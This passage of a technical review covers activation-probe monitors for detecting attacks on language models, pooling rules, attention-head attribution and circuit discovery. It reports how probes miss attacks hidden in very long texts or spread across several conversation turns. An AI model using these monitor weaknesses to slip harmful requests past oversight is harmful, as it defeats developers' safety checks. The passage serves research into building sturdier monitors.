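| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

### Results on long texts

The mean and attention probes failed because of dilution, as in the worked example. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 87.88% of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless long texts, which contradicts their claim at one point that attention probes flag too many long texts.

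On these texts, the mean probe passed 99.13% of the attacks and 99.5% of the harmless texts, so a pass barely changed the odds that a text contained an attack. The selected probe passed 3.03% of the attacks and 98.77% of the harmless texts, so a pass lowered those odds by a factor of about 33. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed seven.

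Poor training may account for some of the mean probe's weakness. In a separate test on public datasets, the researchers' linear mean probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The researchers blame this on training settings chosen for larger probes. But poor training can't explain why the mean probe in the Gemini study missed 99.13% of long attacks but only 13.69% of short ones.

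MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the harmless long texts, which would make it useless as a monitor. Each extra head adds another maximum, which gives harmless tokens another chance to raise the total. The exact figure may be partly due to bad luck, because several MultiMax designs varied greatly between starting points and it was impossible to tell from the validation texts which versions would fail on long inputs. Still, the ordinary MultiMax probe and the moving average also flagged 7.76% and 13.55% of harmless long texts, far more than the selected probe.

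Training on long texts solved the problem without a new pooling rule. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long texts. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe. Attention pooling can therefore handle long texts if the probe learns to weight harmful tokens heavily enough. The rolling window achieves nearly the same result without training on long texts.

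An overall score can mask these failures. The researchers combined the error rates on all their test sets into one weighted average, dominated by false alarms on ordinary traffic. With an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks one-fifth as much, the attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall error, 0.94%. But the probe missed 92.21% of the long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%.

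### Conversations that become harmful gradually

No classifier in the study did well on conversations whose harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, and training on long texts hardly helped the attention probe, which still missed 29.34%. The moving average missed only 5.41%, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, which also discussed security.

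A rolling window of ten tokens can't itself combine a remark in the first turn with a question in the fifth. A probe that uses one can detect the combination only if attention has already brought information about both into the activation at a later token, and if the probe has learned to recognize it. The probes had little chance to learn this from 41 training examples, so the study doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from pooling. A probe trained on thousands of such conversations might do better with the same pooling rule.

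Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation as text, missed 13.51% but flagged 19.67% of the harmless conversations. The false-alarm rates are rough because they appear to come from only 61 harmless conversations, of which the selected probe would have flagged seven (11.48%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve.

The researchers also combined the two approaches. They used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the rest, about 8% of all inputs, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for everything. But inputs with clearly low probe scores are never sent to the larger model, so the combination would still miss long attacks if the probe gave them very low scores.

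### Signals spread over the whole text

Averaging does much better when most of the text is relevant to the answer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as those where it gives medical or investment advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets.

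Attention, mean and softmax pooling did best, with small differences between them. Softmax pooling is a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Using only the last token consistently did badly. The maximum and the 40-token rolling mean came close to the best rules only on a dataset of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in that dataset may depend on specific words, while in most conversations they depend on context from nearly every token.

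This ranking differs so much from the one for Gemini because the texts here were much shorter. The training examples ran from about 20 to 200 words, and no test text was longer than 4,000 tokens. Averaging over a few hundred relevant tokens loses little, but the long Gemini texts contained hundreds of thousands of irrelevant ones.

The probes performed well on average, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test datasets. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. Learned weights also didn't prevent mistakes caused by single words. The attention probe labeled a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed the label when the researchers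 removed the word "emergency".

With few training examples, taking the mean worked best, probably because it requires the least learning. Attention outperformed it once the training set was large enough. Kramár and colleagues also found attention among the best rules on public datasets where training and test texts were similar, with a median AUROC of about 0.98.

### Drug classes in summed activations

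Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from pooling in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to distinguish alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists, drugs that act on the same receptors in opposite ways, and stimulants from depressants. The probes read activations at the tokens of the drug group's name in two Llama-based models, one of them trained further on biomedical text.

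Before the first layer, probes on single tokens were right 52% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%), while probes on the sum of the activations across the name's tokens were right every time. Results in later layers were similar, and the researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread over its tokens and present from the start.

A simpler explanation is that the probe recognizes the name of each drug group. Before the first layer, an activation in these models depends only on the token itself. All 300 prompts for a group contain the same name, so the sum is essentially one fixed vector for each group, and the probe only has to tell two vectors apart. A probe on single tokens has a harder task because the two names share tokens, and a token from "adrenergic" is the same whether "agonists" or "antagonists" follows. The experiment shows that a sum can identify a phrase whose pieces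 are individually ambiguous. Showing that the model represents pharmacology would require a probe that works on the names of drug groups that weren't in its training data.

Khwaja and colleagues also copied activations from a prompt about one drug group into a prompt about another and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the first group. In the early layers, tokens in the middle of a group's name had the strongest effect, which contradicts the usual finding that information about a name collects at its last token. But in their example, the two groups are "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents". The last word is the same in both, so copying its activations in an early layer would change little. The middle tokens may matter most here simply because that is where the names differ.

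### Mean against last token

Studies differ on how the mean compares with the last token, and in some the two carry nearly the same information. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step, and trained probes to detect the error. Mean and last-token probes had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.997, and never differed by more than 0.005 within a model. When the researchers used the probe scores to predict whether the error would spoil the final answer, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53. A probe can detect an error almost perfectly without showing what the model will do about it, so pooling was not the obstacle.

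For one kind of data, the two rules are identical up to a scale factor. Suppose two texts of L tokens differ only in the last one. Earlier tokens can't attend to it, so their activations are the same in both texts, and the difference between the two means is

(x_L − x′_L)/L

where x_L and x′_L are the two activations at the last token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 pairs of claims, where the two differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and the ratio of their lengths was the number of tokens. The mean therefore added no information, but it did make the signal weaker for longer claims. Removing the division raised AUROC by 0.022 for one simple type of probe. On one dataset, the share of claims that this probe called true fell from 66% to 55%.

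Averaging worsens a probe's results even in short texts when the useful information is at the end. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules across 20 domains, using texts of at most 512 tokens.

| Pooling rule | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Most of the loss from averaging came from including the prompt. A mean over the response alone was only 0.020 below the last token.

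In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) also found that text a model generated behaved differently from its prompt. They gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 images, asked it to imagine each scene, and took the activations at the first 128 tokens it generated. They then tested whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a separate vision model represented as similar. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match between the two sets of similarities, the mean activation across tokens scored 0.41, the maximum scored 0.35, and the best single token and a form of attention pooling each scored 0.29.

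Averaging activations over the prompt brought no such benefit, scoring only 0.18. Early tokens in a prompt can't use information from later ones, so the average includes positions where the model has read only part of the caption. By the time the model generates text, it has read the whole caption, and different tokens seem to describe different aspects of the scene. The advantage of averaging over generated tokens disappeared when the researchers paired captions with the wrong images, so averaging does not automatically raise the score. But the score measures how a large set of texts is arranged by topic, and a good arrangement does not guarantee that an average will reveal one dangerous sentence.

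The maximum also has advantages in texts of ordinary length. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements made by language models, it beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and question-answering dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC on average. These answers may contain only a few tokens that reveal the error. On another dataset, LongFact++, the maximum gained 2.4 points in one comparison and nothing in the other. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for recognising sentences about environmental matters, while the maximum worked best for social matters and corporate governance. According to the paper, the environmental task was easier, so the last token already held a good enough summary.

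### Choosing a rule for a signal

These results depend on where the signal is and how much irrelevant text surrounds it. The mean works well for a property that most tokens reflect, such as tone or overall stakes, provided that the probe is used on texts about as long as those it was trained on. The mean should cover only the model's response where possible. Using only the last token works well when the model has just read everything relevant and is about to act on it, but poorly when the text ends with something unrelated.

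For a short request in a text of unknown length, a rolling window is safer than either. The window should be roughly as wide as the signal, because a 40-token window would reduce the score of the ten-token request in the worked example from 8 to 1.6. The plain maximum makes sense when a single token carries the signal, such as a password, if the developer can make it rare enough for other tokens to cross the threshold by chance. Attention pooling can adapt to any of these cases when the training texts resemble those the monitor will be used on. Many comparisons still leave out the rules designed for long inputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, covers only last-token, mean and attention pooling.

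Whichever rule a probe uses to combine scores, the developer has to set the threshold on harmless texts as long as the longest the monitor will read. This takes much less compute than training on long texts, since it only requires running a finished probe, and it would have revealed that the MultiMax probe flagged 82.14% of harmless long texts. The developer also has to measure missed attacks at the same length, because the attention probe flagged no harmless long texts, and that result doesn't show whether it detects attacks.

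## Explaining where attention heads look

A model's attention patterns set how much weight it gives to each position, as a pooling rule does for an outside classifier. SAEs and probes ignore these patterns, and the first attribution graphs took them as given. On many prompts, these methods miss the step that determines the answer.

### Frozen attention patterns

At position i, a head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ C xⱼ to the residual stream, where C is its OV matrix. If the attention weights Aᵢⱼ are constants, doubling a feature at position j doubles its contribution at position i, and the contributions of different features add up. Attribution graphs need this property because each edge represents one feature's share of an effect. But in a real model the weights depend on the activations, so doubling a feature can change the weight on its own position and, since the weights add up to one, on every other position.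 Its effect then depends on everything else in the text. Freezing the weights at their values on the prompt avoids this problem.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an attribution graph that misses how the model chose its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say in what year World War II ended, given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The original attribution graph has a direct edge from features for the letter "B", at option B, to the output "B". This edge shows that the model copied the letter from option B, but not that it chose this option because attention heads gave it more weight than the others. If the model had wrongly answered "C", the graph could have looked much the same, with "C" in place of "B".

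The first graphs also added up the contributions of all the heads that link two features, so they didn't show which head was responsible for an edge. Neither omission matters much when the deciding step happens in an MLP. But Kamath and colleagues report that the missing information made the graphs useless for many prompts.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The weights come from a score for each pair of positions, sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ, where B is the head's QK matrix. Position i, which receives the information, is the query, and position j is the key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

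Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two activations when the other stays constant. An SAE writes the activations as sums of features, xᵢ = Σₘ fₘdₘ + rᵢ and xⱼ = Σₙ gₙdₙ + rⱼ, where f and g are the feature values at the two positions, d stands for the feature directions, and r contains the SAE's constant term and its reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

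sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (dₘᵀ B dₙ) + terms that contain rᵢ or rⱼ

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. For a given head and pair of features, the number dₘᵀ B dₙ is the same in every text. The pair raises the score if this number is positive and lowers it if it is negative. Suppose that a feature for having to answer a multiple-choice question has value 2 at the final position, that a "correct answer" feature has value 1.5 at option B, and that the number for this pair is 1. The pair then adds 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 to the score for option B. If everything else contributes 1 to the score of each of the three options, the scores are 1, 4 and 1, and option B gets 91% of the weight.

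The products add up exactly to the score, so the method loses nothing at this stage. But 100 active features at each position would give 10,000 products. Researchers sort them by size and read the top of the list, which again assumes that magnitude measures importance. If a score comes from thousands of small products, the top of the list won't explain it.

### Which head is responsible

A head's scores are worth explaining only if the head affected the answer. For each edge in a graph, Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed. If the source feature has value aₛ and direction vₛ at position j, and the target has value aₜ and direction vₜ at position i, the loading of head h is

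aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Cₕ vₛ) Aₕ(i, j)

The part in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and the last factor is the head's attention weight. An analyst can use the loadings to find the important heads and then use QK attribution to explain their attention weights.

This is practical only between neighbouring layers. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can pass through one head or none in each, which allows 33⁵, or about 39 million, routes. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge passes through at most one head. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being analysed.

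### Repeating a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call this kind of repetition induction. The original graph showed only that the second "Sally" came from the first. Using the new method, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. First, one set of heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which gained a feature for following "Aunt". These heads' attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads favoured names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attended to "Sally" and copied it.

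To test the second step, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. They reduced the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature affects where the heads attend.

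The researchers had to change many heads, probably because later heads compensated by attending to "Sally" when they normally would not. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. Freezing attention patterns can therefore also hide backup mechanisms.

A head can attend to the same token for several reasons at once. In a version of the prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends at the second "Mary", a "Mary" feature at the query matched a feature for the token after "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions also matched each other. These two pairs contributed independently to the attention score, while mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little. Kamath and colleagues consider even this account greatly simplified, because other pairs also added to the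 score.

### Choosing an answer

In the World War II question, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They tended to attend to this feature somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the final position contained a feature for answering a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and, in two other versions, also adding it to option A or option C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism. They could only partly explain how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other positions.

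*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this can't be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question, so in general it can't mark one as correct. Yet Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. In this case and two others with smaller Llama models, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders.

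The result is a problem for any explanation that relies on the "correct answer" feature alone, but a list of heads doesn't show which features drew their attention. The same head could respond to a "correct answer" feature in one order and to something else in the other. QK attribution on the Llama heads could distinguish these possibilities.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, but the attention heads that select an answer often gave more weight to the wrong one.

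QK attribution linked this to a feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative. This feature, at the query position, lowered attention scores by interacting with features for harmful phrases at the keys. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature. Weakening the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, and weakening it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

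The mechanism seems to disrupt the choice more than it steers the model towards wrong answers, since 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The explanation is also incomplete, because weakening the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer. Still, an auditor could use a probe to find that the model represents the correct answer, and an SAE to find that a refusal feature is active, but would need the QK circuit to see how the refusal feature changes which answer the model selects.

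### Similar features, different heads

The head that carries information can matter as much as the information itself. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

Two sets of heads compared the colour with the banana directly. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and wrote a feature for plausible properties. The other attended to it when the colour did not fit and wrote a feature for clashing statements. In both cases, much of the input came from fairly general noun features at "banana". The specific features varied somewhat, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The graph became informative only after the researchers separated the heads. When they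 weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", they responded to a match between the second number, 5, and a feature at "23" for numbers spaced 5 apart. The researchers again found no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum.

### Competition, position and other limits

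Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, so a large product doesn't necessarily explain why a head attended to one position instead of another. In the example with scores of 1, 4 and 1, raising the score of option A to 6 would reduce the weight on option B from 91% to 12%, although every product for option B stayed the same. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change any of the weights. An analyst therefore has to compare the products at different positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute all the products, including negative ones, at every position, but they have no automatic way to identify which competing positions matter.

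Position causes another difficulty. In models that encode it by rotating vectors inside attention, the score becomes

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B(i − j) xⱼ

with a different matrix for each distance. The same two features may therefore raise the score when they are 5 tokens apart and hardly affect it when they are 50 apart. This information about distance is not in the residual stream, so it doesn't appear among the features. An analyst can compute the products with the right matrix, but has to repeat the calculation at other distances to separate the effect of distance from that of content. If a story mentioned several aunts, the heads in the "Aunt Sally" example would probably need to favour the most recent one, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how they would do so.

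The results also depend on the SAE, since anything it fails to reconstruct ends up in an unexplained error term. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues avoid SAEs in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). They choose a property and collect many queries, each with one key that matches it in that property and another that doesn't. They then average the matrix qkᵀ separately over the matching and non-matching pairs, where q and k are the query and key vectors. The difference between the two averages isolates the directions that the head uses to match the property, provided the two groups don't differ in other properties. Averaging works here because the method first multiplies each query by its key, which preserves the relation between them.

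Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads they had trained to match two hidden variables. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping two keys' coordinates in these dimensions moved all the attention from one key to the other, while swapping random dimensions had much less effect. When the head had too few dimensions, it represented the variables in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered them correctly. The researchers also found directions for word categories and for binding in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. However, like a probe, the method finds only properties that someone has chosen in advance.

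Steering a model can also disrupt its attention. *Don't Lose Focus* argues that adding a steering vector to a model's activations often harms reasoning because it changes how queries match keys, which shifts attention towards less informative tokens. An intervention on the residual stream can therefore change an answer through heads unrelated to the mechanism being tested. Changing a feature only inside selected QK circuits, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, reduces this risk.

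### The same heads in ordinary text

An attention head may behave differently in ordinary text than on the task where researchers found it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining single heads across a large body of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of the heads that measure line width in the line-breaking task has three unrelated functions. It attends from one line break to the previous one, as the earlier study found. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability") and from the last three digits of a year to the first (from "776" to "1" in "1776"). The queries, keys and outputs for the three functions form separate clusters, and together the functions account for most of the examples the researchers looked at.

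The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 this way, and QK attribution on individual years showed a sensible pair of features, one for "1" and one for the last three digits. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. So an explanation can be right for every example an analyst examines and still not predict what the head does on other examples.

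The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is also active on other kinds of text, and none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. In the examples that Luger and colleagues studied, it copied content that the model had marked as relevant, whether in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification or a dialogue. Different features marked the content in each case. Their directions in the residual stream were nearly perpendicular, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. This makes it more plausible that the Llama heads could use different features depending on whether the question or the options came first. Luger and colleagues think their head probably has a single function, but they haven't yet described it precisely enough to test.

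A third head attends to things that don't belong. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance. This happens because the head's QK circuit gives low scores to cities that belong to the country. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key weights transformed them, the similarity was −0.47, and the similarity between a country and foreign cities was close to zero.

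In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The two words have no obvious connection. QK attribution showed that the main contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambia feature at "a".

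The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the names of the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head responds to a mismatch. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so something specific to Ivory Coast seems to contribute. Anyone who looked only at which words the head connects would have dismissed the example as noise.

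Each of these examples concerns a single pair of positions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a priority rule, such as attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, and that their analyses so far would not reveal such a rule.

### Replacing attention with simpler heads

If one head has several functions, and one function is spread over several heads, single heads are the wrong units to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for evidence of such spreading by training a network whose features could move between positions using any combination of a layer's attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head's pattern, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. An SAE trained on two layers together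 also needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs.

This makes it likely that attention functions are spread over heads and layers, but the evidence is indirect. More than a year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in several together.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key features. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more made little difference. They couldn't match the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features, and they suspected that the reasons a head attends to a token are too complex to capture with pairs of single directions.

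A team at Fudan University went further and replaced whole attention layers. In He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, the replacement is called Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. It receives the same activations as the original layer, at all positions, and training minimises the difference between the outputs of the two. Each Lorsa head computes one number,

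zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

and writes it along one fixed direction in the residual stream. Only the heads with the largest z are active at each position. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, He and colleagues trained about 32,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 128 active at a time. Groups of 128 heads share a QK circuit, so a layer has only 256 different ones.

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to functions that are spread over several original heads. One, which repeats the word "you" in contexts where it has appeared before, draws almost equally on two heads of the small model Pythia-160M. In Llama, when the prompt was "36+62=", three Lorsa heads together identified the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8; only 36 meets all three conditions. On an automated interpretability test,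 Lorsa did better than SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

The team has since combined Lorsa with features that imitate the MLPs to form "Complete Replacement Models". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes these available for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their attribution graphs include the Lorsa heads as nodes. Unlike the first attribution graphs, they also show which pairs of query and key features caused each head to attend from one position to another.

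Lorsa's explanations of why it attends to a position may not apply to the original model. Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, and its training rewards the right output even if it attends to different positions or for different reasons. He et al. report that the learned circuits are not simply copies of the originals. QK attribution on the original heads avoids this problem, though it still depends on an SAE to describe the activations.

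Lorsa also simplifies only part of a head. Accuracy dropped considerably when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in the QK circuits, so they kept the original number. Luger and colleagues note that these circuits remain difficult to interpret and that restricting each head's output to one direction fragments broad functions, such as copying any earlier word. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model itself further to make its attention sparse.

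### How much averaged attention explains

An average can describe the part of attention's behavior that is the same in most texts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how large this part is. For each head, they computed the average attention that one vocabulary entry, such as "October", gives to another, such as "was", across 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text. They then ran the network's layers on one vector per vocabulary entry, using these averages in place of the attention patterns, and compared the results with the true average activation for each entry.

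The table shows the cosine similarity for the 1,000 most common entries, averaged over layers, after subtracting the mean of all the vectors. A value of 1 would mean that two vectors point in the same direction.

| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| How often words occur near each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
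| No context, each entry on its own | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

Average attention was the best predictor in all three models. The comparison with word counts is less informative for Qwen because the calculation was numerically unstable. Results were worse for two Llama models, mainly because an MLP's output for an average activation can differ from the average of its outputs. Predictions of attention's own contribution were about as good for Llama as for the others.

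These predictions are of averages, and averaging over thousands of texts removes most of what is specific to each text. Even so, the typical error for GPT-2 was 43% of the typical distance between an entry's average activation and the mean of all these averages, and for Qwen it was 64%.

The method also assumes that a head's attention to a word is unrelated to what the word carries in that context. For an attention weight A and a transferred value v,

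average of Av = (average of A) × (average of v) + covariance of A and v

and the method drops the last term. Suppose a head gives a word a weight of 0.9 when its value is +1 and a weight of 0.1 when its value is −1, and the two cases are equally common. The true average contribution is 0.4, but the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Adler and colleagues found that dropping the covariance did little harm to their predictions of average activations, although it carries information about the particular context. In the Zambia passage, an average by word would treat the "a" that carried a Zambia feature like any other "a".

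A second experiment measured the effect on a model's predictions. For each position, the researchers took the average weights for the words present, rescaled them to add up to one, and combined them with the average value that each word transfers. They substituted the result, which doesn't depend on word order, for the output of every head in three Pythia models at 19 stages of training. The substitution applied only to the 1,000 most common vocabulary entries, which make up 65% of positions, so the experiment probably understates the total effect.

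For roughly the first 100 training steps, substituting averaged attention made almost no difference, although the models' predictions were improving rapidly. The models had learned which words tend to occur together but made little use of their order. The difference began to grow at around step 128, rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form, and kept growing afterwards. At the end of training, the largest of the three models (12 billion parameters) predicted text better than the smallest (160 million), but averaging attention removed most of that advantage.

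Averages are more useful as a baseline. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their outputs on ordinary text differed from the averaged prediction. Heads that earlier work had linked to learning from context ranked near the top. For some tasks, a single pass through the model selected heads about as well as slower methods based on interventions. An auditor could use such a ranking to decide which heads to examine with QK attribution.

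### Classifiers that read attention

A classifier can also use attention as its input. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, read answers to multiple-choice questions from individual heads by measuring how strongly a head's query matches the keys at the different options. They argue that these scores reveal knowledge that a model may fail to express because it struggles with the answer format. Their baseline is the option the model itself rates highest, so a gain over it doesn't show that attention contains anything a probe on activations would miss.

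Each head computes its attention pattern from the activations that enter its layer, so in principle attention patterns add no information to the full set of activations. But a linear probe at one position reads much less than the full set. Suppose one position has a feature u and another has a feature v, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. If a head's score is uv, the score is positive exactly when the two features match, so a classifier that reads the score only needs to check its sign. Neither feature alone gives any information about whether they match, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the two separates matches from mismatches.

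The banana heads make this kind of comparison, but the result then activates a feature for plausible properties or one for clashing statements. A probe on a single later activation might detect that feature. Attention is therefore most likely to help a classifier in the layers before the model has recorded the result of a comparison.

Attention patterns also lack much of the information in activations. In the swapped-boxes experiment, they encoded an object's place in the list but little about the object itself. For a text of 900,000 tokens, each head also has about 400 billion attention weights, and a monitor would again need a pooling rule to reduce them to one decision.

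A fair comparison would train both kinds of classifier on the same texts and let the activation probe read the same pairs of positions as the attention classifier. One version of the probe should be able to multiply the activations at the two positions together. If that version did as well as the attention classifier, the attention scores would be a convenient summary of the activations, and ordinary probes would be weaker because they read one position at a time.

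## Attribution scores that cancel or vanish

Researchers need to know which heads matter before they can explain why those heads attend where they do, and automatic circuit discovery is meant to find them. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with a connection from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers score each connection on each example, average the scores over the examples, and keep the smallest set of top-scoring connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. A connection that scores too low is left out of the explanation, regardless of what it does in the model.

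### Activation patching and its approximation

Activation patching is the most direct way to score a component. It copies activations between prompts, as the swapped-boxes study did. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right completion is "John". If copying one activation from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second makes the model more likely to predict "Mary", that activation carries information about which name to choose.

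Each copy needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating all the effects with the gradient formula introduced earlier, which multiplies the change in an activation by the rate at which a measure of the output changes with it. This takes only two forward runs and one backward run, which computes the gradients. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than separate runs for all the heads at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Edge attribution patching applies the same formula to connections between model components.

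The formula assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. Nanda found it accurate for the outputs of most heads and layers but poor for whole residual streams, and recommends it for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. A connection's score for a whole text is the sum of its scores at each position.

### What the sum hides

Suppose three connections have these scores at the five positions of a short prompt:

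| Connection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
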